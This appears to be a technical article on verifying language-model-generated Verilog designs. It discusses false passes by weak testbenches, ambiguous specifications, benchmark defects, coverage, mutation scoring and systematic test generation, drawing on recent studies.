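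The formal step matters less for the stronger models, but all five models in the table are old. The modules are also far harder than those in RTLLM, so the two sets of percentages don't form a trend.

### Community chip projects

*NotSoTiny* (December 2025) reports the widest gap between tests and proofs. Its designs come from Tiny Tapeout, an educational programme that manufactures many people's small circuits together. For each task, the researchers removed the body of one module from a project, gave a model the rest of the code, and asked it to write the missing part. After filtering, they had 1,114 tasks, averaging 118 lines.

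They ran the projects' own tests on code from three models, and 95–97% of whatever compiled passed. Then they compared the output of 11 open-weight models with the original modules:

| Model | Compiled | Equivalent to the original |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 86.8% | 23.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 77.0% | 20.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 0528 | 77.7% | 20.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 76.6% | 19.0% |

If 96% of Qwen3-Coder's compiling designs passed their tests, about 83% of all its attempts did, and 72% of those passing designs were not equivalent to the original. Much of this is because the projects' tests are thin, and a testbench that checks almost nothing will pass almost any design. Only 26% of projects have both more than one assertion and coverage of at least 80%.

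The 72% is still a poor estimate of violations because the tasks have no written specification. The model has to infer the module's job from the surrounding code, and the check measures how closely the result resembles the original designer's module. If the original counted to 49 and nothing else in the project determines that number, the model can only guess it. A module that differs from the original only in situations that never arise in the project would also fail, even though the chip would work just as well. The model would also have to reproduce any bug in the original to pass.

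The proof method adds to the overstatement. The researchers kept only the tasks where their script could successfully compare the original module with itself, which cut 3,062 tasks to 1,114. The remaining tasks suit the tool, but a correct module with a different internal structure can still be much harder to prove equivalent than an identical copy. *NotSoTiny* also warns that the induction, which covers 30 cycles, may miss faults that appear only after a long sequence of states. That would understate the failures, but the effect is probably small compared with that of the missing specifications. The result is good evidence that these projects' tests are useless for judging a module, but weak evidence about how often the models' modules were wrong.

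### Using another testbench as the judge

Tan and colleagues used a different way to avoid the problem of arbitrary choices in a reference. They ran the designs that had passed AutoVeriFix's Python-based tests through the official testbenches of VerilogEval and RTLLM, and counted any that failed as wrong.

The fall from 28.4% to 7.60% on RTLLM v2 with GPT-4 was typical. Across four sets of problems, coverage feedback cut the share of GPT-4's accepted designs that were wrong from 22–29% to below 9%. For GPT-3.5, the share fell from about 30% to below 12%. The system requested more tests whenever the existing ones ran less than 85% of the Python code. This does not directly measure how much of the Verilog the tests ran.

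More tests of this kind probably can't eliminate the remaining errors, because a design that matches a faulty Python version passes no matter how many tests the model adds. GPT-4's three faulty Python versions on RTLLM v2 could account for most of the final 7.60%.

All these percentages are likely to be too low, because a wrong design that passes both testbenches counts as correct. There could be many such designs, given what the *GateTruth* audit found in RTLLM. Faulty official testbenches have the opposite effect, because they fail correct designs. Li and colleagues list five RTLLM problems, a tenth of the benchmark, whose testbenches give unreliable results, which is enough to matter for a figure as small as 7.60%.

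*NoTB* (Alvanaki, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also used official testbenches as the judge, for CVDP problems, but accepted designs based on agreement between models. The researchers collected solutions from four model families, used a formal tool to group equivalent designs, and accepted a problem's largest group if all four families had contributed to it. They accepted a group for 19 of 70 problems, and one of the 19 failed the official tests. With so few cases, their 95% interval allows an error rate of up to 25%. The one failure may be a mistake that all four families shared or a fault in the official testbench. When tests written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the formal tool, 57% of the accepted groups were wrong.

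### Security requirements the model never saw

A design can also pass all its tests and still be unsafe to use. *HardSecBench* (Chen, Shuai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a configuration register that software may write once and then lock. The generated code passes its read and write tests, but other hardware can write to memory directly through a second access path, which never checks the lock.

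The benchmark has 924 tasks, 599 in Verilog and 325 in C for firmware. The tasks cover 76 entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of security flaws. Each task has separate lists of functional and security requirements, with a test for every requirement. The model receives only the functional list.

They tested 18 models in two ways. In the single-attempt setting, the model could fix compiler errors but saw no test results. In the repair setting, a second model reported functional failures for up to five rounds, without mentioning security. The figures are the shares of requirements that passed:

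| Model | Functional, one attempt | Security, one attempt | Functional, after repair | Security, after repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 93.9% | 42.5% | 97.7% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 91.7% | 40.0% | 97.3% | 45.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 91.7% | 37.5% | 97.1% | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.3% | 32.1% | 97.0% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 73.7% | 28.1% | 95.9% | 39.6% |

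Repair raised the weakest model's functional score to within two points of the best, but no model met half of the security requirements. Taking the best of five attempts helped only a little, with GPT-5.1 reaching 53.9%. These figures combine Verilog and C tasks. On the Verilog tasks alone, models met 44.9% of the security requirements and did worst on those about memory and those about power, clocks and reset.

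The percentages count requirements, so they don't show how many whole designs had a flaw. More importantly, Chen and colleagues left these requirements out of the specifications on purpose, to see whether the models would add protections unasked. A design can't violate a requirement that its specification doesn't contain, so reading the result as a false-pass rate of more than 50% overstates the problem. When the prompt named the relevant classes of weakness, the larger commercial models did considerably better.

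The same figures probably overstate how secure the designs are. The tests caught on average 70% of deliberately planted faults, so some insecure designs must have passed. Agents that all ran on one language model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote the requirements, reference solutions and tests. Experts who examined 100 of the tasks found them largely sound, but some requirements may still be stricter than an engineer would ask for.

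### Newer models

Apart from the zero for o1-preview, which rests on eight passes, the lowest false-pass figure comes from an experiment with GPT-5.5. Zhu and Ranawat (2026), in *What Do RTL Repair Benchmarks Actually Measure?*, planted one fault in each of a set of small designs from VerilogEval and RTLLM, for example by swapping a plus for a minus. GPT-5.5 then repaired each design twice, once with only a tool's error report and once with the specification as well. For 79 designs, the researchers got a definite formal verdict on both repairs. They also simulated each repair beside the original design for 200 cycles. Their counts imply this table:

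| | Equivalent | Not equivalent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Passed simulation** | 110 | 1 | 111 |
| **Failed simulation** | 39 | 8 | 47 |
| **Total** | 149 | 9 | 158 |

Only 1 of the 111 repairs that passed simulation was not equivalent to the original, but 39 of the 47 that failed were equivalent. Nearly all the disagreement between simulation and proof arose because the simulation compared outputs from the first cycle, before some registers had a defined value. When Zhu and Ranawat applied a proper reset first, the two methods agreed on all 158 repairs.

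The 1 in 111 rate comes from very favourable conditions. The model started from code that was correct except for one small fault, so its repair was likely to match the original in every arbitrary choice, and the designs are short enough for 200 cycles to test them well. The rate is probably higher when a model writes a module from a specification, because it has many more chances to make mistakes that the tests don't cover.

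*CktFormalizer* (2026) reports results for 156 designs that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote from scratch, with compiler feedback, for VerilogEval. Of these, 147 passed simulation. All 147 also passed synthesis, but between five and nine failed each later check, including physical layout and gate-level simulation. So a few per cent of this model's passes had problems that RTL simulation didn't reveal. The share that violates the specification could be higher or lower, because a layout failure can occur in a design that meets the specification, and gate-level simulation can miss untested cases just as RTL simulation can.

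Wang and colleagues' benchmark has results for several models from 2025, but it checks designs only for equivalence with the original. It has no testbench results to compare with the equivalence proofs, so its data don't give a false-pass rate.

None of these 2026 studies directly counts violations of a written specification. To count them, researchers would take the designs from a current model that passed their tests and find a counterexample for each design that differs from the reference. An engineer would then decide which clause of the specification, if any, the design violates on that input. The engineer would also have to check the designs that are equivalent to the reference against the specification, because the reference could be wrong.

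## Settling what the specification requires

Before looking at any test result, a reviewer needs a list of what the design has to do. The way to get one is to split the specification into clauses, each small enough that a design either satisfies it or violates it. Take this description of a counter:

> The module `dec` has inputs `clk`, `rst` and `en`, a 4-bit output `count` and a 1-bit output `last`. On each rising clock edge, `count` goes up by one if `en` is 1. After 9 it returns to 0. `rst` resets the counter. `last` signals that the counter has reached its final value. The circuit should be small.

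| No. | Requirement | How to check it | What is unsettled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The module has this name and these ports | Reading | Nothing |
| 2 | `count` goes up by one at a rising edge if `en` is 1 | Test or proof | That it otherwise stays the same is only implied |
| 3 | `count` goes from 9 to 0 | Test or proof | Nothing |
| 4 | `rst` resets the counter | Test or proof | Synchronous or asynchronous |
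| 5 | `last` signals the final value | Test or proof | Whether it also needs `en` to be 1 |
| 6 | The circuit is small | Reading | No limit given |
| 7 | (not in the text) Value of `count` before the first reset | Test or proof | Zero or undefined |

A clause is testable if some simulation could show a violation, and provable if an engineer can write it as a rule for a formal tool. Most clauses about outputs are both, though some, such as one requiring the product of two wide numbers, are easy to test but hard to prove. Clause 6, which concerns the circuit's size, is neither, because size doesn't affect anything at the ports. A reviewer could read the gate count from a synthesis report but would have no limit to compare it with.

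The unsettled reset style can decide whether a design passes. Suppose `count` is 6 and `rst` rises halfway between two clock edges, then stays at 1 past the next edge:

| Moment | Synchronous reset | Asynchronous reset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Just before `rst` rises | 6 | 6 |
| Just before the next clock edge | 6 | 0 |
| Just after that edge | 0 | 0 |

A testbench that compares outputs just before each edge rejects one of these designs, but one that compares them just after each edge accepts both. Similarly, a testbench that requires `count` to be 0 from the start rejects a design that leaves it undefined until the first reset. Clauses 4, 5 and 7 each have two possible answers, so the description allows eight different circuits, and an engineer could defend any of them.

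### Vague, contradictory and missing requirements

Clause 5 is vague because its words have more than one reasonable meaning. Clause 7 is missing. The document would be contradictory if it also contained a waveform in which `count` reached 10.

In *VeriLadder*, Rajabi, Yang and Patnaik (2026) set a strict standard for a specification without such defects. It must "determine" its circuit, meaning that every circuit that satisfies it behaves identically at the ports. They applied an approximate test of this to 14,385 designs from a training dataset in which GPT-3.5 had written both the instructions and the code. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote five designs from each instruction, and an equivalence checker compared them with the original code. At least one of the five matched for only 26.1% of the instructions. Adding the exact list of ports raised this share to 36.7%. When a second model that could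 see the code rewrote the instructions, the share rose to 78.2%, although the median length of the instructions did not increase. For state machines, the share rose from 4.2% to 65.6%.

Engineers probably write better specifications than GPT-3.5 did, so 26.1% is a poor estimate for industrial documents. The standard is also stricter than a reviewer needs, because an author may leave an output unspecified on purpose. But one match in five doesn't prove that a specification determines its circuit. One rewritten encoder specification counted as a success with two matches.

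Missing information was the most common weakness, with 73% of the instructions scoring 3 or lower on a five-point scale for completeness. But statements that contradicted the code did more damage. When they were the only weakness, Haiku reproduced the circuit 19.0% of the time, compared with 54.9% when the only weakness was missing information.

A vague specification also gives a reviewer less to check. In *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation* (2026), a model wrote 15 assertions from a moderately ambiguous version of one specification and 8 from a highly ambiguous version.

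### Defects in benchmark problems

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RTL-BenchMT*, looked for these defects in three of the standard benchmarks. They ran several models and collected the problems that every model failed. An agent then analysed each failure in three steps:

1. It compared the generated code with the reference code to find where they differ.
2. It read the description to decide whether the generated code follows it.
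3. If the code does, it compared the description with the testbench to find the mismatch.

Human engineers checked the flaws it reported, which fall into three kinds:

| Kind | Example | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Syntax | The description omits the module name `TopModule`, and GPT-4o writes `TopLevel` | The testbench can't find the design |
| Syntax | A code sample in a CVDP description contains an error, and models copy it | The design doesn't compile |
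| Functional behaviour | The testbench expects a register to start at 0, and the description gives no initial value | Correct logic fails |
| Functional behaviour | The description doesn't specify a synchronous or asynchronous reset | The model has to guess |
| Diagram | A Karnaugh map (a grid giving the output for each input combination) numbers the input bits differently from the testbench | The inputs don't line up |

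The paper puts the share of ambiguous problems at around 10% in each benchmark, but its own counts are mostly lower:

| Problem set | Failed by every model | Flawed | Flawed share of the set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VerilogEval Machine v1 | 13 of 143 | 11 | 7.7% |
| VerilogEval Human v1 | 21 of 156 | 14 | 9.0% |
| VerilogEval Human v2 | 18 of 156 | 8 | 5.1% |
| RTLLM v1.1 | 8 of 50 | 5 | 10.0% |
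| CVDP, category 2 | 11 of 94 | 4 | 4.3% |
| CVDP, category 3 | 28 of 77 | 5 | 6.5% |

The true shares could be higher, because the method examines only problems that every model failed. Of the 99 such problems in the table, 47 were flawed, so when every model fails a task, its description is worth checking as closely as the models' code.

Zhang, Liu and Li (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Errors of LLM-Generated RTL Code*, reached similar numbers by sorting the errors of individual models on VerilogEval by hand:

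| Model | Faulty designs, out of 156 | Errors from ambiguous descriptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 83 | 10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 65 | 8 |
| CodeV-R1 7B | 52 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 17 | 5 |

In one example, the description doesn't make clear whether an enable signal acts when it changes or for as long as it is 1. The reference design uses the first meaning, and the model's code uses the second. The examples also include missing initial values.

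Ambiguity in the specification accounts for about a tenth of the weaker models' faulty designs and for 5 of DeepSeek's 17. A better model makes fewer other mistakes, but it can't infer a reset style that the specification omits. These counts depend on judgement. Zhang and colleagues' example of ambiguity is a problem that a model solved after they clarified the text, but clearer text also helps a model that misread an adequate description.

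### When the description changes to fit the test

When *RTL-BenchMT* finds a mismatch between the description and the testbench, it treats the testbench as correct and rewrites the description. A reviewing agent checks that the new text keeps the basic meaning and doesn't leak the reference code, but its rules allow the rewrite to change the functionality slightly to match the testbench.

Rewriting the description to match the testbench is reasonable where the description doesn't specify the behaviour. The testbench may then be the only record of what the author wanted, and for a benchmark any definite answer is fairer than none. Rewriting is much harder to justify where the description is clear. If the text requires a synchronous reset and the testbench checks for an asynchronous one, changing the text puts every design that followed the original in violation. On a real chip, other engineers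 may already have built software or neighbouring circuits from the original text, so the testbench should be presumed wrong unless the author confirms otherwise.

When an instruction and its code disagree, Rajabi and colleagues also rewrite the specification to match the code, even if the code is probably faulty. They are preparing training pairs, so the text has to describe the code accurately, but a reviewer who did the same would find every design compliant.

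### What an engineer's answer is worth

In *VClare*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how specification defects affect code generation by having a model insert them into sound descriptions. The model wrote one vague, one contradictory and one incomplete version of each of 156 VerilogEval problems. DeepSeek-v4-flash's pass@1 on these problems fell from 81.8% to 39.2%. On 53 larger designs with several modules, it fell only from 35.8% to 34.2%. The researchers attribute the smaller drop to repetition in long specifications, which lets the model recover a damaged statement from the text around it. The drop may also be smaller because the model already failed most of these designs for unrelated reasons.

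The original testbenches checked all of these designs, so a design failed if the model interpreted a vague clause in a reasonable but unintended way, even though the design complied with the altered text. The drop therefore measures how often the model missed the original intention rather than how often it violated the specification it received.

Zhao and colleagues then tried two ways of repairing the defective specifications with very little human effort. In the first, a model lists up to three pairs of statements that seem to conflict. For each pair, an engineer marks one statement as right or the pair as irrelevant, and the model edits only the wrong statement. One problem describes a 100-bit rotator, a register whose bits shift in a circle. In the original text, `load` replaces the contents instead of rotating them, but the inserted defect requires the circuit to do both in one cycle.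 With the defect, only 10% of designs passed. After the engineer picked the original statement, all ten new designs passed.

The second method leaves the text alone. The model writes several designs and a testbench, and the system groups designs whose outputs match on every test. It then finds the first test on which the two best-supported groups differ and asks the engineer which output is right. These are DeepSeek's pass rates on the small problems:

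| | Contradictory | Vague | Incomplete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No repair | 33.5% | 33.7% | 50.4% |
| Engineer chooses between statements | 55.6% | 31.8% | 44.7% |
| Engineer chooses between outputs | 43.7% | 41.3% | 58.1% |

Choosing between statements works for contradictions because the right answer is already in the text. A gap has no right statement to choose, so the model invents one, and the pass rate goes down. Choosing between outputs helps with all three defects because the engineer supplies information that the text lacks. The overall pass rate was 39.2% without repair, 41.6% with grouping alone, and 47.7% with the engineer's answer, so most of the gain came from that answer.

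The gap between the methods widened on the larger designs. Choosing between outputs raised the overall rate from 34.2% to 49.8%, while choosing between statements lowered it to 23.6%, as the model often failed to find the inserted defect in a long text and damaged sound statements instead. Telling the model to repair the specification by itself worked worst, at 20.8% on the small problems and 13.0% on the large ones. A reviewer should therefore not let a model fill gaps in the specification unsupervised.

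### Using disagreement to find unclear clauses

Bing and Li (2026), in *SpecLens*, use differences between designs to locate the clauses that need attention. A model writes eight designs from the specification. It also extracts the behavioural requirements and writes an input sequence aimed at each. The system simulates the designs on a sequence, groups those with identical outputs, and measures the disagreement as an entropy:

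$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of designs in group *k*. For the counter, a sequence that raises `rst` between clock edges might put six designs in a synchronous group and two in an asynchronous one, which gives *H* ≈ 0.81. If all eight agree, *H* is 0.

When designs disagree, a model compares their outputs with the specification, picks the output that fits best, and writes an extra constraint, such as "reset acts only on a rising clock edge". The system then generates eight new designs with the constraint and keeps the constraint only if the entropy falls. On VerilogEval v2, o3-mini at medium effort scored 86.2% with this method, compared with 84.0% without the entropy check and 82.6% with a prompt containing two worked examples.

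A fall in entropy shows that the constraint made the designs agree, but the opposite constraint, "reset acts at once", would do that just as well. Designs can also disagree because some contain mistakes. SpecLens derived a constraint for a VerilogEval problem about negating a binary number that arrives one bit at a time, where some designs responded a cycle late. Zhang and colleagues give a failure on the same problem as an example of a model's weakness at designing state machines. So a reviewer can use disagreement to decide which clauses to reread, but shouldn't take the majority's answer as the requirement.

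Models sometimes don't follow the text even when it is clear. RTLLM includes an arithmetic unit whose description defines the LUI instruction as using the upper 16 bits of input `a`. Designs from ordinary prompts often implemented the standard LUI instead, and the testbench accepted them. Bing and Li changed the description to the upper 8 bits, and the models still frequently wrote the standard version. SpecLens followed the text and failed the testbench. The original sentence may be a mistake, since the testbench matches the usual meaning of LUI, but only the description's author can confirm that.

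They found seven RTLLM tasks in which the testbench and the specification disagree. They revised the testbenches, whereas *RTL-BenchMT* revised the specifications.

### When every design agrees

SpecLens treats a clause as clear if all the designs behave alike, but this check can miss an ambiguity through sampling chance alone. If each of eight designs independently has a 5% chance of taking the second reading of a clause, all eight take the first reading 66% of the time ($0.95^8$), and the reviewer doesn't learn that the clause has two readings.

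A model can also interpret an ambiguous instruction the same way every time. Rajabi and colleagues describe an instruction for a circuit with four one-bit inputs, `a` to `d`, that outputs 1 "when the input is a multiple of 3". Haiku wrote five designs, and all of them treated the inputs as one 4-bit number. The original code instead adds the four bits and tests the sum. For the input 1100, the 4-bit number is 12, so the designs output 1, but the sum is 2, so the original code outputs 0. Haiku's interpretation is arguably more natural, and the original code may well be wrong. Either way, comparing the five designs would not have revealed the ambiguity.

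*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error "self-consistent" when a model's default answer and all 15 further samples have the same incorrect meaning.

Experiments with ordinary software show how often separate programs fail together. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) took twelve models' solutions to 224 problems and let groups of programs vote on each output. Groups of five achieved 44% of the reliability gain that voting would have produced if the programs had failed independently, and groups drawn from a single model achieved less than 30%.

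Using different models helps but doesn't remove the problem. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers separately implement the same missile-launch specification. Coding agents wrote 48 programs that passed an initial screen. On a million random inputs, there were 429 on which two or more programs failed, against about 115 expected if failures were independent. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different agents in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. The main cause was a clause that needed the smallest circle containing three points, where many programs computed the circle passing through all three. Another cause was a real ambiguity about how to measure an angle.

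Changing a clause is an easy way to check whether the designs agree because of the specification's text. If they stay the same when the requirement changes, as they often did with LUI, the model is reproducing something it learned in training. Rajabi and colleagues altered one fact at a time in thousands of specifications. Haiku implemented the change in 86.6% of attempts and wrote the original design in 6.4%. For the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B, the figures were 58.2% and 13.9%. Changing a clause wouldn't have exposed the "multiple of 3" problem, though, because the model could still treat the inputs as one number after a change to "multiple of 5". To find such problems, a person has to go through every clause, even when the designs agree, with a fixed set of questions about clock edge, reset style, initial value, signed or unsigned numbers, priority between control signals, and the ends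 of each range.

### Choosing a reading before giving a verdict

For each gap on the list, the reviewer can ask the author, apply a fixed order of precedence, or accept any reasonable reading.

Asking the specification's author gives the most reliable answer, but it takes time, and the author may have left the company or never considered the case. Concrete questions are quicker to answer. "Is the reset synchronous?" is good, but "`count` is 6 and `rst` rises between clock edges; should `count` change at once?" is better because the author can answer it without interpreting any terms.

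An order of precedence might put prose above tables and tables above waveforms. It resolves contradictions between them immediately and treats every design alike, but it picks the wrong statement whenever someone has updated a table but not the prose. It also can't fill gaps or resolve contradictions between statements of the same rank. RTLLM's specification for a first-in, first-out buffer, for instance, gives two conflicting definitions of the buffer's depth.

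Accepting any reading avoids rejecting designs for a choice the specification left open, but it weakens the test. Bing and Li revised the buffer's testbench to check only the behaviour both definitions share. A design that used one depth for its storage and the other for its "full" signal might pass such a test, although it fits neither definition. A stricter test has a separate check for each reading and requires the design to pass at least one completely. Even then, two blocks that comply under different readings may not work together.

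Reviewers have to settle what a clause requires before they judge a design, because the verdict depends on it. A counter with an asynchronous reset violates clause 4 if the reset must be synchronous, but complies if either style is allowed. A reviewer who puts off the decision until a test fails already knows which answer would let the design pass, and may decide differently for the next design. Writing tests, or a contract for formal proof, also requires a definite clause.

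For the counter, the reviewer should ask the author about clauses 4 and 5, since other blocks may depend on when `count` clears and when `last` rises. Any initial value is acceptable if the author confirms that the system always resets the counter before using it. The reviewer also needs a gate limit from the author for clause 6, and without one should record that nobody can check that clause.

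## Checking the testbench before trusting its verdict

After settling the clauses, a reviewer can turn to the testbench. It is also a program, often written by a language model, and it can pass a faulty design or fail a correct one. Its expected outputs are the place to start, because adding tests can't correct a wrong expected value.

### Where the expected outputs come from

The expected outputs have to come from the specification. A test writer who works them out by reading `div16`, the faulty divider, will see that `valid` falls after one cycle and write that down as correct. The test then passes, although the specification requires the circuit to hold its result until the receiver takes it.

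VeriRefine, the system in *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs*, prevents this by giving its test generator only the written specification, without the generated RTL, the reference design, the official testbench or any external verification plan. A model first turns the specification into a plan that lists the ports, clock and reset behaviour, assumptions, behaviours to check and test scenarios. The scenarios include a pseudo-random run of 80 cycles for combinational designs or 200 for designs with registers. The model then writes code that drives the inputs, and a fixed script adds the design and the comparison.

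This keeps the choice of tests independent of the code, but the testbench still needs a source of correct outputs. For VerilogEval problems, the script compares the design with the benchmark's reference design, so any mistake or arbitrary choice in that reference can affect the verdict. Withholding the code also doesn't help if the same model writes both the code and the tests and misreads the same clause of the specification both times.

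A test writer can, however, safely use the code to choose inputs. *AgentDV* gives a model the parts of the RTL that earlier tests missed and prompts it to write a test that reaches them. For registers, the expected values come from the register map, a machine-readable table of addresses, reset values and access rules, which an ordinary program turns into a checker. If a register read doesn't match the map, the system keeps the failing test as evidence of a possible bug in the design. The map covers only registers, so it can't supply the expected output of a cipher, for example.

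A reviewer can check whether the testbench is independent of the code by picking some of its expected values and tracing each to a clause in the specification. If a value can be traced only to the code, matching it is not evidence that the design complies with the specification.

### What a coverage report can show

Coverage figures are most useful when they are low, because each gap identifies a missing test:

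| Measure | What a gap reveals | What 100% leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Line | Code that never ran | Whether the results were right, and any behaviour that has no code |
| Branch | An `if` or `case` outcome that never occurred | Whether the values near the boundary work |
| Condition | Part of a compound condition, such as `a` in `a && b`, that never decided the outcome | Conditions that interact over several cycles |
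| Toggle | A signal bit that never changed | Whether it changed at the right time |
| State transition | A step between two states that never happened | Steps that the design should have but lacks |
| Functional | A listed situation that never arose | Situations that nobody listed |

*DVBench* found that test environments with high coverage were more likely to catch every fault, but some still missed at least one. Agents built environments for 95 designs, and the benchmark ran each environment on ten mutants (copies of the design with one deliberate fault each). With the best agent, 35 environments reached at least 90% line, condition, branch and toggle coverage, and 25 of those caught all ten faults. Of the 60 that fell short of that coverage, 28 also caught all ten.

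In *VeriBugBench*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how often a fault changes an output. They generated 7,358 single-fault versions of 45 open-source projects, using 19 kinds of change based on real bug fixes. The projects' own testbenches ran 73.6% of the code lines on average, but only 36.0% of the faults in an average project changed the recorded outputs. When GPT-4 added inputs, the averages rose to 76.8% and 39.5%.

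In one project, a memory, the original testbench wrote and read address zero 100 times, and 22 of 86 faults changed an output. The added tests swept through the addresses, read and wrote at the same time, and tried reading with reads disabled. They raised the count to 31.

These percentages understate how well the inputs work, because the totals include faulty versions that don't compile and changes that don't affect behaviour. However, Meng and colleagues counted any difference in the recorded outputs, even if the project's own checker would not have reported it.

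### Mutation scores

Mutation analysis tests the inputs and the checker together. A reviewer takes a trusted design, makes mutants of it and runs the testbench on each one. The score is

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{K}{M-E}$$

where *M* is the number of mutants, *E* the number that behave exactly like the original, and *K* the number that the testbench rejects. With 200 mutants, 20 of them equivalent to the original and 153 caught, the score is 153/180, or 85%. The 27 survivors are worth more to a reviewer than the percentage, since each describes a test that is missing.

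Take the divider's testbench again, with its 1,000 random pairs and a receiver that is always ready, and run it on mutants of a compliant divider:

| Change to the compliant design | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Adds the divisor instead of subtracting it | Testbench catches it |
| Inverts the error flag | Testbench catches it on the first pair |
| Leaves out the zero-divisor case | Survives in 98.5% of runs |
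| Lowers `valid` after one cycle, whatever `ready` is | Always survives |
| Replaces `n != 0` with `n > 0` | Equivalent, because `n` is never negative |

The two non-equivalent surviving mutants show that the testbench has no tests for a zero divisor or a slow receiver. The mutants have to be made from a design that implements the behaviour being tested. Small changes to `div16` would not produce the `valid` mutant, because `div16` never reads `ready`.

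The mutation score depends heavily on which mutants are excluded as equivalent to the original. *GateTruth* excluded 72 mutants by manual reasoning, but when it audited its 60 testbenches, they caught 36 of those mutants, which proves that those 36 were not equivalent. A reviewer should therefore run every mutant first and give the survivors to an equivalence checker. In the example above, if 10 of the 20 excluded mutants were real faults that the testbench missed, the score would fall to 153/190, or 81%.

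Mutants that don't compile can't be used to judge the tests, so they should be left out of the score. Mutants that hang are harder to classify. *GateTruth* retries them once with a longer time limit and counts them as missed if they still hang. Under this rule, RTLLM's testbench for a Booth multiplier scores 81.8%, but it scores 100% if its two hanging mutants are excluded. If timeouts count as catches instead, running many simulations in parallel can cause errors, because each simulation runs more slowly and a mutant that would survive on its own can time out.

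Two rounds of corrections cut the number of *GateTruth* testbenches that caught at least 95% of their mutants from 60 to 46. RTLLM's testbenches had a median score of 74.0% but caught only 56.8% of all mutants, because the larger designs had weaker tests. In the third of designs with the most mutants, the median was 61.4%. The testbench for the 8-bit adder was tested on only one mutant, but missing it was a serious failure because the mutant inverted the sum.

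Mutants made automatically, such as by swapping one operator for another, contain only certain kinds of fault, which may not resemble the mistakes language models make. In *DVBench*, experts instead wrote the mutants from the specification. One is a first-in, first-out buffer that drops a value equal to the one before it, so a testbench catches the fault only if it sends the same value twice in a row.

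Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, but Validate the Instrument*, screened their mutants before using them. Each had to compile, keep the original ports and pass synthesis. A formal tool had to show that it differed from the original and from the other mutants of the same design. A legal input sequence also had to expose the difference at an output, so there were no equivalent mutants to subtract.

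### Choosing the inputs systematically

Random inputs reach some situations many times and others never. Huang, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Testbench Generation for LLM-Driven HDL Design and Verification-Oriented Data Curation*, built a tool called STG that chooses inputs more evenly. It writes testbenches from templates and compares the design with a trusted reference. It sorts the input ports into clock, reset, control and data by their names and widths. For a combinational circuit it then tries every combination of the control inputs, with several random data values for each, which makes

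$$2^{b_c} \times N_s$$

tests for $b_c$ control bits and $N_s$ data samples. With eight control bits and two samples, that is 512 tests. The same number of purely random tests would miss any given control combination 13% of the time, so a bug confined to one operating mode could easily slip through.

For circuits with registers, STG applies the control combinations over many clock cycles, once without resets and once with resets at random times. It also compares outputs mid-cycle, which catches errors that disappear by the next clock edge.

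To test the tool, Huang and colleagues had the open model GPT-OSS-120B write about ten correct and ten incorrect versions of each VerilogEval reference design, 3,046 in all. They compared STG with testbenches that the same model wrote and refined over up to five rounds:

| | Designs | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both judged correctly | 2,734 | 89.8% |
| Only STG judged correctly | 236 | 7.8% |
| Only the model-written testbench judged correctly | 27 | 0.9% |
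| Both judged wrongly | 49 | 1.6% |

STG judged 97.5% of designs correctly, and the model-written testbenches judged 90.6% correctly. The two methods gave the same verdict on 91.4% of designs, including 49 that both got wrong. In 193 of the 236 cases where only STG was right, the model-written testbench had passed a faulty design. About half of the designs were faulty, so the model-written testbenches passed at least one in eight of the faulty ones.

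Better inputs probably explain only part of the gap. STG had a trusted reference, but the method used for the model-written testbenches normally has the model work out the expected outputs itself, so some of the false passes may come from wrong expected values.

Trying every control combination doesn't help with rare data values. STG would treat the divider's 16-bit divisor as data, so each sample would still have only a 1 in 65,536 chance of being zero. Trying every combination also helps little with states that take a long, specific sequence of inputs to reach. On a circuit that detects one particular 15-bit sequence, STG's random inputs never reached the last four of the circuit's 15 states.

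STG has another mode for such circuits, which extracts the state machine from the code and drives the design through each transition, and it covered all 30. But the tool extracts that state machine from the design under test, so it won't test for a transition that the design should have but lacks. Port names also don't show which input sequences the specification forbids, so an engineer has to add those restrictions. Otherwise, the tool may reject a compliant design for behaving differently from the reference on inputs that should never occur.

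### Judging a testbench without a trusted design

A new circuit often has no reference design to run or mutate. *CorrectBench* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead checks the testbench against many unreliable designs. GPT-4o writes a testbench and 20 designs from the same specification, and the system runs every design through every test scenario. If at least 70% of the designs disagree with the testbench on a scenario, the system concludes that the testbench is wrong there, unless more than 25% of the designs match the testbench on every scenario. With 20 working designs, this exception changes the verdict only when exactly 14 disagree on a scenario and the other six match on every scenario.

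The method relies on the designs making different mistakes. If each design independently had a 30% chance of getting a scenario wrong, 14 or more of the 20 would get it wrong only about once in 3,800 trials. If that many designs disagreed with the testbench, the testbench would therefore almost certainly be faulty.

On 1,560 testbenches whose quality was already known, the rule judged 88.85% correctly. The full system also has the model correct a rejected testbench or start again. A testbench counts as good if it accepts the reference design and agrees with the golden testbench on at least eight of ten mutants, so a good testbench can still be wrong about two. The full system's final testbenches were good in 70.13% of cases, compared with 52.18% for an earlier system without the rule and 33.33% for a plain prompt. The full system's share was lower for circuits with registers, at 54.93%.

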